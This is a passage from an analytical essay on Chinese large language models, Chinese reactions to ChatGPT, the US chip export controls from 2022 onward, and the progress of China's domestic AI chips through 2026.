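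BAAI issued a statement on April 13 promising an investigation by outside experts and apologised on Twitter the next day, according to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022). Sha Yuan, the lead author, withdrew the paper on April 20. Chinese journalists suspected that senior researchers had given students as little as a week to write a section.

By then Carlini had asked readers not to start a witch hunt. He wrote that about 1% of accepted papers contained a higher share of copied text than the survey did. The affair is evidence of poor supervision in a rushed project with too many authors. We can learn little from it about BAAI's models, which other teams had built and documented separately, and Clark's reading depended more on who had signed the survey than on its prose.

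### Ding and Xiao's 26 models

Ding and Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied 26 large models that Chinese developers released between 2020 and 2022. They used papers and announcements, interviews with researchers at leading laboratories, and discussions on WeChat and Zhihu.

Ding and Xiao judged that the best Chinese models were not far behind the best Western ones. They relied partly on parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance, which is hard to reconcile with their own warnings about Wu Dao 2.0. Shared tests are better evidence. For example, the English version of ERNIE 3.0 set a new record on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. But developers had trained and tested many of the 26 models only in Chinese, so much of the sample could not be compared with Western models.

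Public money mattered more than in the West. The government-sponsored labs BAAI, Peng Cheng Lab and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou funded or directly built many of the models. China had usually funded research through individual grants, and the two researchers thought that pooling money, staff and computers suited such expensive projects better.

Most developers used Nvidia chips, and only three of the 26 projects explicitly reported doing without them. The US would exploit this dependence with its export controls of October 2022. Computing power was already short in some places. Alibaba had planned to train its PLUG model on 128 A100 chips for 120 days but cut this to 35 days. The report's compute figures need checking before reuse. It lists 96 A100 chips for GLM-130B, which is apparently the number of servers, when the actual number of chips is 768. The amount of compute it lists for the model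 is also about seven times too low by the 6ND rule.

In January 2023 the pair found four models or platforms open to the public. Applicants for Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B had to describe their background and intended use, while BAAI's and Baidu's platforms had no such screening.

They found that 12 of the 26 papers or announcements discussed bias, misuse or environmental harm. Inspur's researchers, for instance, published an example in which Yuan 1.0, prompted with opinions about patriarchy, tied women's social status to their fertility. Clark had written in 2021 that leaving out bias was typical of Chinese research organisations, and the count shows that this was too sweeping. But the count is generous, because some of the environmental passages are about making training cheaper, which a company wants anyway. Without a matching sample of Western papers, nobody can say whether 12 out of 26 is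 unusually low.

### Chinese reactions to ChatGPT

Dependence on foreign models worried Chinese researchers before ChatGPT. OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 in China, and a BAAI expert warned in 2021 that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". In a December 2022 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT: China's AI Researchers React*, Huang Minlie, the Tsinghua professor whose speech Baidu had cited, called access to OpenAI's models a bottleneck and said that China must have its own large models.

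Huang, who a year earlier had been reviewing the progress of Baidu's benchmark project, also called academia's constant pursuit of new benchmarks a waste of resources. He said the models behind ChatGPT looked unimpressive on benchmarks, perhaps even worse than their predecessors, and that OpenAI's real advantage was data from users. A product attracts users, their conversations improve the model, and the better model attracts more users.

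Li Di, chief executive of the chatbot company Xiaoice, thought the excitement was overblown. He considered ChatGPT a research breakthrough but doubted it would have an immediate commercial impact. He said OpenAI's experience came from years of concentrating on language models and that others could replicate it. Wang Yonggang of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures was more worried about Chinese entrepreneurs who were relabelling their products as generative AI. Li sold a rival chatbot and Huang had founded a company that made one for emotional support, so neither was a neutral observer.

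Ordinary users in China reached ChatGPT through online tutorials and small apps inside WeChat, according to ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT: How China Plays*. A technology outlet gave it a classic school problem about a cage of chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 feet. It answered 36 chickens and 4 rabbits instead of 23 and 12. Another outlet asked what would happen if China ended its zero-COVID policy. ChatGPT predicted more deaths and economic damage when answering in Chinese, but began with a possible economic boost when answering in English.

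The scepticism did not slow the industry down. Zhang (2023) reported in *China's ChatGPT Fever* that by February 2023 every major Chinese technology company was working on a chatbot and the city of Beijing was planning to support domestic models.

### The 2022 judgements in late 2026

By December 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were Chinese. They were some months behind the strongest closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In April 2026 Ding covered the V4 release from DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, in issue #356, "DeepSeek as Road Builder". None of the 26 models he and Xiao sampled came from DeepSeek.

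Ding was right about Wu Dao 2.0, which had dropped out of discussion two years after its launch. His broader complaint that Westerners overestimate Chinese AI is less accurate now, because Chinese models are only months behind and there is less room to overestimate them. Clark correctly predicted that Chinese models would spread widely, but he expected a state-backed academy to spread them, and companies did much of it. GLM-130B, a university project backed by a start-up, was closer than Wu Dao to the company involvement that came later.

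Li Di underestimated how quickly ChatGPT would change the business, though he was right that others could replicate OpenAI's experience. The Baidu researchers' doubts about sparse models did not last. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was a sparse mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek reported both its total number of parameters and the number active on each token.

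## The October 2022 US chip controls and the response in China

In late August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to customers in China. Tsinghua had finished training GLM-130B on A100s in early July. On October 7, the US government issued general rules on chips, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and the work of Americans in Chinese chip factories.

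### The August letter

Nvidia disclosed the letter in a stock market filing on August 31. TechNode's *US bans Nvidia and AMD from shipping high-performance GPU chips to China* (2022) reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had all adopted the affected chips, and that Nvidia's rival AMD had received a similar notice. Nvidia and AMD each earned about a quarter of their revenue in China. The filing cited US concerns about "military end use", according to CSET, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In June, CSET researchers had shown how the Chinese military sought Nvidia products through intermediary distributors. Nvidia could continue to service existing A100 customers until March 1, 2023.

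Nvidia's shares fell nearly 9% on September 1, and the company expected to lose $400 million in revenue if Chinese customers refused its unrestricted products, according to Nixon Peabody's *US sets restrictions on export of certain advanced AI chips* (2022). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, soon played this down, saying in Caixin's *Nvidia Has 'Alternatives' to Restricted Chips for Chinese Market, Chief Says* (2022) that less advanced chips could meet the needs of the "vast majority" of Chinese customers. China's commerce ministry demanded that the US stop at once and treat Chinese companies like other foreign ones.

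The letters bound only the companies that received them, and firms that built A100s into servers had received none. When asked about this gap at an October briefing, Kendler replied that the new rule now applied (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022).

### What the October rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports.

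| Subject | What needed a licence | From |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Certain advanced tools; any US item for a Chinese factory making advanced chips; parts for Chinese equipment makers | October 7 |
| Work by US persons | Supplying or servicing such a factory, even with goods outside US export law | October 12 |
| AI chips | Chips above two performance limits, and computers containing them | October 21 |
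| Supercomputers | Chips and other items for Chinese machines of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet | October 21 |

A factory counted as advanced if it made logic chips (which perform calculations) with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND flash storage with at least 128 layers.

The law firm Fenwick pointed out that the restriction on "US persons" was unusual for an export rule and worked more like a sanction. The term includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. An American engineer in China who serviced a Japanese machine at a 14-nanometre factory would therefore need a licence, even if US export law did not cover the machine. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it too hard to tell which chips would end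 up in weapons.

Under the rule's "foreign direct product" provisions, the US also claimed authority over foreign-made chips above the limits if their makers had used certain American technology or software. A Chinese company that designed its own AI chip and had it made in Taiwan could therefore need American permission to import it. BIS applied similar provisions to 28 Chinese organisations already on its blacklist, the Entity List.

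BIS would apply a presumption of denial to most applications, but would review those for factories in China owned by American or allied companies case by case. Kendler described the measures as narrow and said they would disrupt trade as little as possible. She also cited National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's new aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, rather than a relative advantage. Even if the list of products was narrow, that aim gave Washington a reason to extend it whenever China caught up.

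### Why the A100 needed a licence and the A800 did not

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Kendler gave the first as 300 TOPS (trillion operations per second) on 16-bit numbers. The rule multiplies the speed by the number of bits, so the limit is 16 × 300 = 4,800. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) quotes the second as 600 GB/s, summed over both directions and all connections except those to volatile memory.

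Nvidia's published specifications give the following results.

| | Limit | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits (TOPS) | 300 | 312 | 312 |
| Bits × TOPS | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Links to other chips (GB/s) | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Licence needed | | Yes | No |

The A800 was an A100 with slower links. Its ordinary connection to the rest of the computer added about 64 GB/s, but its total bandwidth was still well under 600 GB/s.

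The A800's disadvantage depended on the job. A program that fits on one chip runs as fast on an A800 as on an A100. In large-model training, the chips in a server constantly exchange results, and each exchange takes 600/400 = 1.5 times as long on A800s. If a training step on A100s spends 80% of its time on calculation and 20% on these exchanges, the same step on A800s takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 times as long. Engineers can reduce this slowdown by letting the chips calculate while they exchange data.

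Nvidia was selling to China again by November. In *U.S. chip export restrictions against China likely to backfire*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, Li (2022) warned that the rules could cost other American chipmakers billions if they did not follow Nvidia's example.

### How people in China responded

ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* collected early reactions and found them surprisingly muted. The Communist Party's congress opened nine days after the US announced the controls, and nobody in China had an interest in highlighting a setback to one of the party's main goals. The muted response is therefore poor evidence of what officials expected.

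Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, argued that global supply chains grew out of market forces and companies' own choices. Breaking them up for political reasons, she said, would also hurt the United States and weaken an already fragile world economy. The China Semiconductor Industry Association argued that if Washington invoked national security for each trade measure, the uncertainty would damage the goodwill that chip companies had built up over decades.

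Semiconductor Bellweather (半导体风向标), a leading WeChat account on the industry, advised blacklisted companies to give up on making 7-nanometre chips with American tools and to make older kinds on Chinese machines. It argued that the market for chips at 90 and 55 nanometres was much bigger, and that factories with mainland funding accounted for only 5% of world production. It said Chinese factories should expand quickly and put Chinese equipment and materials first, because toolmakers improve only when factories use their tools. It also warned against falling for an American "honey trap" and returning to the old suppliers. It expected work on older chips to lead eventually to advanced ones.

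According to Caixin's *The Sweeping Impact of New U.S. Semiconductor Restrictions* (2022), the business magazine's cover story predicted that the personnel rules would cause a brain drain, supercomputers would run into trouble, and chipmakers would have to make do with old technology. But Caixin also asked whether the restrictions might stimulate local technology, and it expected American firms to suffer as Chinese customers looked for more reliable suppliers. The Huxiu article in ChinAI #172 had already predicted a scramble for semiconductor engineers.

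The economist Larry Lang made the boldest optimistic case. He argued that the United States had crushed Japan's chip industry in 1985 because it held 55% of the world market. China now held 73%, he said, so it had the market advantage, which technology could outweigh only temporarily. His readers were unconvinced, and one replied that by this logic China should already lead in every field. Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, said that America was running out of options and that China should simply concentrate on its own development.

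The case of the chip designer Biren supports Lang's readers, since strong demand and good designers were not enough without a factory. SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* rated Biren's AI chip the most advanced that any Chinese firm had in production, and one Nvidia employee considered Biren a bigger threat in AI training than Intel or AMD. Biren had plenty of funding and many engineers from Nvidia's Shanghai office. But it had designed the chip for a 7-nanometre process at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, so the new rule could apply to it.

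### Tighter rules, smuggling and reversals

The A800 could be exported to China without a licence for about a year. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the limit on data transfer, so the A800's score of 4,992 was enough on its own to require a licence. It also added a test of performance relative to chip size.

By then, Chinese laboratories had bought many of the chips with slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a weakened H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 rule. The company estimated that the final training run cost $5.576 million, or about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen objected that this figure leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments and is therefore a poor guide to the model's real cost. V3 is still good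 evidence that the limit on data transfer did not prevent the training of competitive models.

The controls on chipmaking had mixed results. In August 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The WeChat account had called it unrealistic for blacklisted companies to pursue such chips. According to Fortune's *The U.S.'s efforts to stymie Chinese chip production are not watertight* (2023), the controls were having a big effect, though perhaps less than the White House had hoped.

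The US also tightened controls on Chinese chip designers, blacklisting Biren and Moore Threads. Moore Threads, a start-up that makes graphics chips, began laying off staff within weeks. Che reported in *Chinese AI chip start-up Moore Threads* that the company's founder, Zhang Jianzhong, rejected the idea that this was "a moment of darkness" for Chinese graphics chips.

Some buyers found other ways to get Nvidia's best chips after the controls. In *ChinAI #255*, Ding featured an article on how Chinese companies did this, under a title that mentioned panic buying, speculative booms and "whack-a-mole". The title of a September 2024 issue described the US approach to the chip war as "unstrategic". In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case against a smuggling network that it accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

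By then, Beijing was also restricting the trade. In 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits, in return for 15% of the revenue. China told its leading cloud companies to stop buying it while officials examined alleged security threats, according to *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* in Tom's Hardware. On January 13, 2026, Washington approved exports of the much stronger H200 with a 25% fee, according to Moretti's *U.S. chip policy on China* (2026) in Beijing Review. But that May, Jordamøn (2026) wrote in *Two Can Play at That Game* that Beijing was blocking the chips Washington had spent years deciding whether to sell.

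Later events have supported the semiconductor association's warning about uncertainty. A Chinese cloud company that planned its data centres around Nvidia had to adapt to changes in American policy in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026. Mao Ning's argument is weaker now, because Beijing also overrode companies' choices when it told them to stop buying the H20.

### Domestic chips by 2026

The domestic industry did grow. Moore Threads listed its shares in Shanghai in December 2025, two years after the layoffs. Its revenue rose 147% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).

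The controls probably explain only part of Chinese chipmakers' gains. China had been subsidising chipmakers for years before 2022, and Beijing's instruction to stop buying Nvidia's H20 gave domestic sellers customers they might otherwise have lost.

Manufacturing remains difficult. Epoch AI, a research group, compared Huawei's 2026 AI chip, the Ascend 950, with its predecessor, the 910C. Each 910C combined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of these pieces reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and its two pieces are only about 400 square millimetres each.

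Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the pieces because larger ones are more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of good pieces is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where A is the area of a piece and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger pieces would be free of defects, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. Huawei gets more usable silicon this way but has less room for circuits on each chip.

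Huawei planned to release a version of its 950 chip at the end of 2026 with 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, which came out in 2024, has 141 GB and 4.8 TB/s. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a report from China's main AI conference, called the limits on computing power real but found that the Chinese industry was adapting around them.

Software is another obstacle. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly gave up training a model on Huawei's chips because of unstable performance, slow links between them and the limits of CANN, the toolkit programmers use to run code on Huawei's chips. Ding devoted issue #361, published around the start of June 2026, to what CANN could do for China's independent computing capacity.

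A month later, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reported that Meituan had trained it entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese processors, a first for a model of this size. Ding included the release in ChinAI issue #365, where he also rejected outlets' claims that the latest models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were trained entirely on Chinese chips. "That's just not true," he wrote. Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training it on them, and press reports often fail to distinguish the two.

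Most of the new Chinese chip companies are aiming to make chips for running models, an easier market than chips for training them. A 2025 review of the computing industry by the technology outlet Leiphone, translated in ChinAI issue #348 in early 2026, found that newly listed designers such as Moore Threads were competing with Nvidia's 4090 and not with its best training chips.

American critics and supporters of the controls now disagree mainly about how long the controls can delay China. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) argued that they were slowing China's chip industry enough to preserve a military advantage, though not destroying it. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) replied that people no longer asked whether controls could contain China, only "for how long" they could delay it. The evidence on chips favours Asia Times,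 since Chinese designers are still behind Nvidia after four years. The evidence on AI models supports its argument less, because the best Chinese models trail by only months.

Wei and Solingen had asked, in response to Ding's theory, whether dependence on foreign technology can hold a country back no matter how skilled its workforce is. The Leiphone review also bears on this question. In early 2025, vendors sold hospitals and local governments "all-in-one machines", servers with a DeepSeek model already installed. The boom lasted about four months. Many companies had the hardware but found that "they lack the technical capabilities to maintain the system" and gave up.
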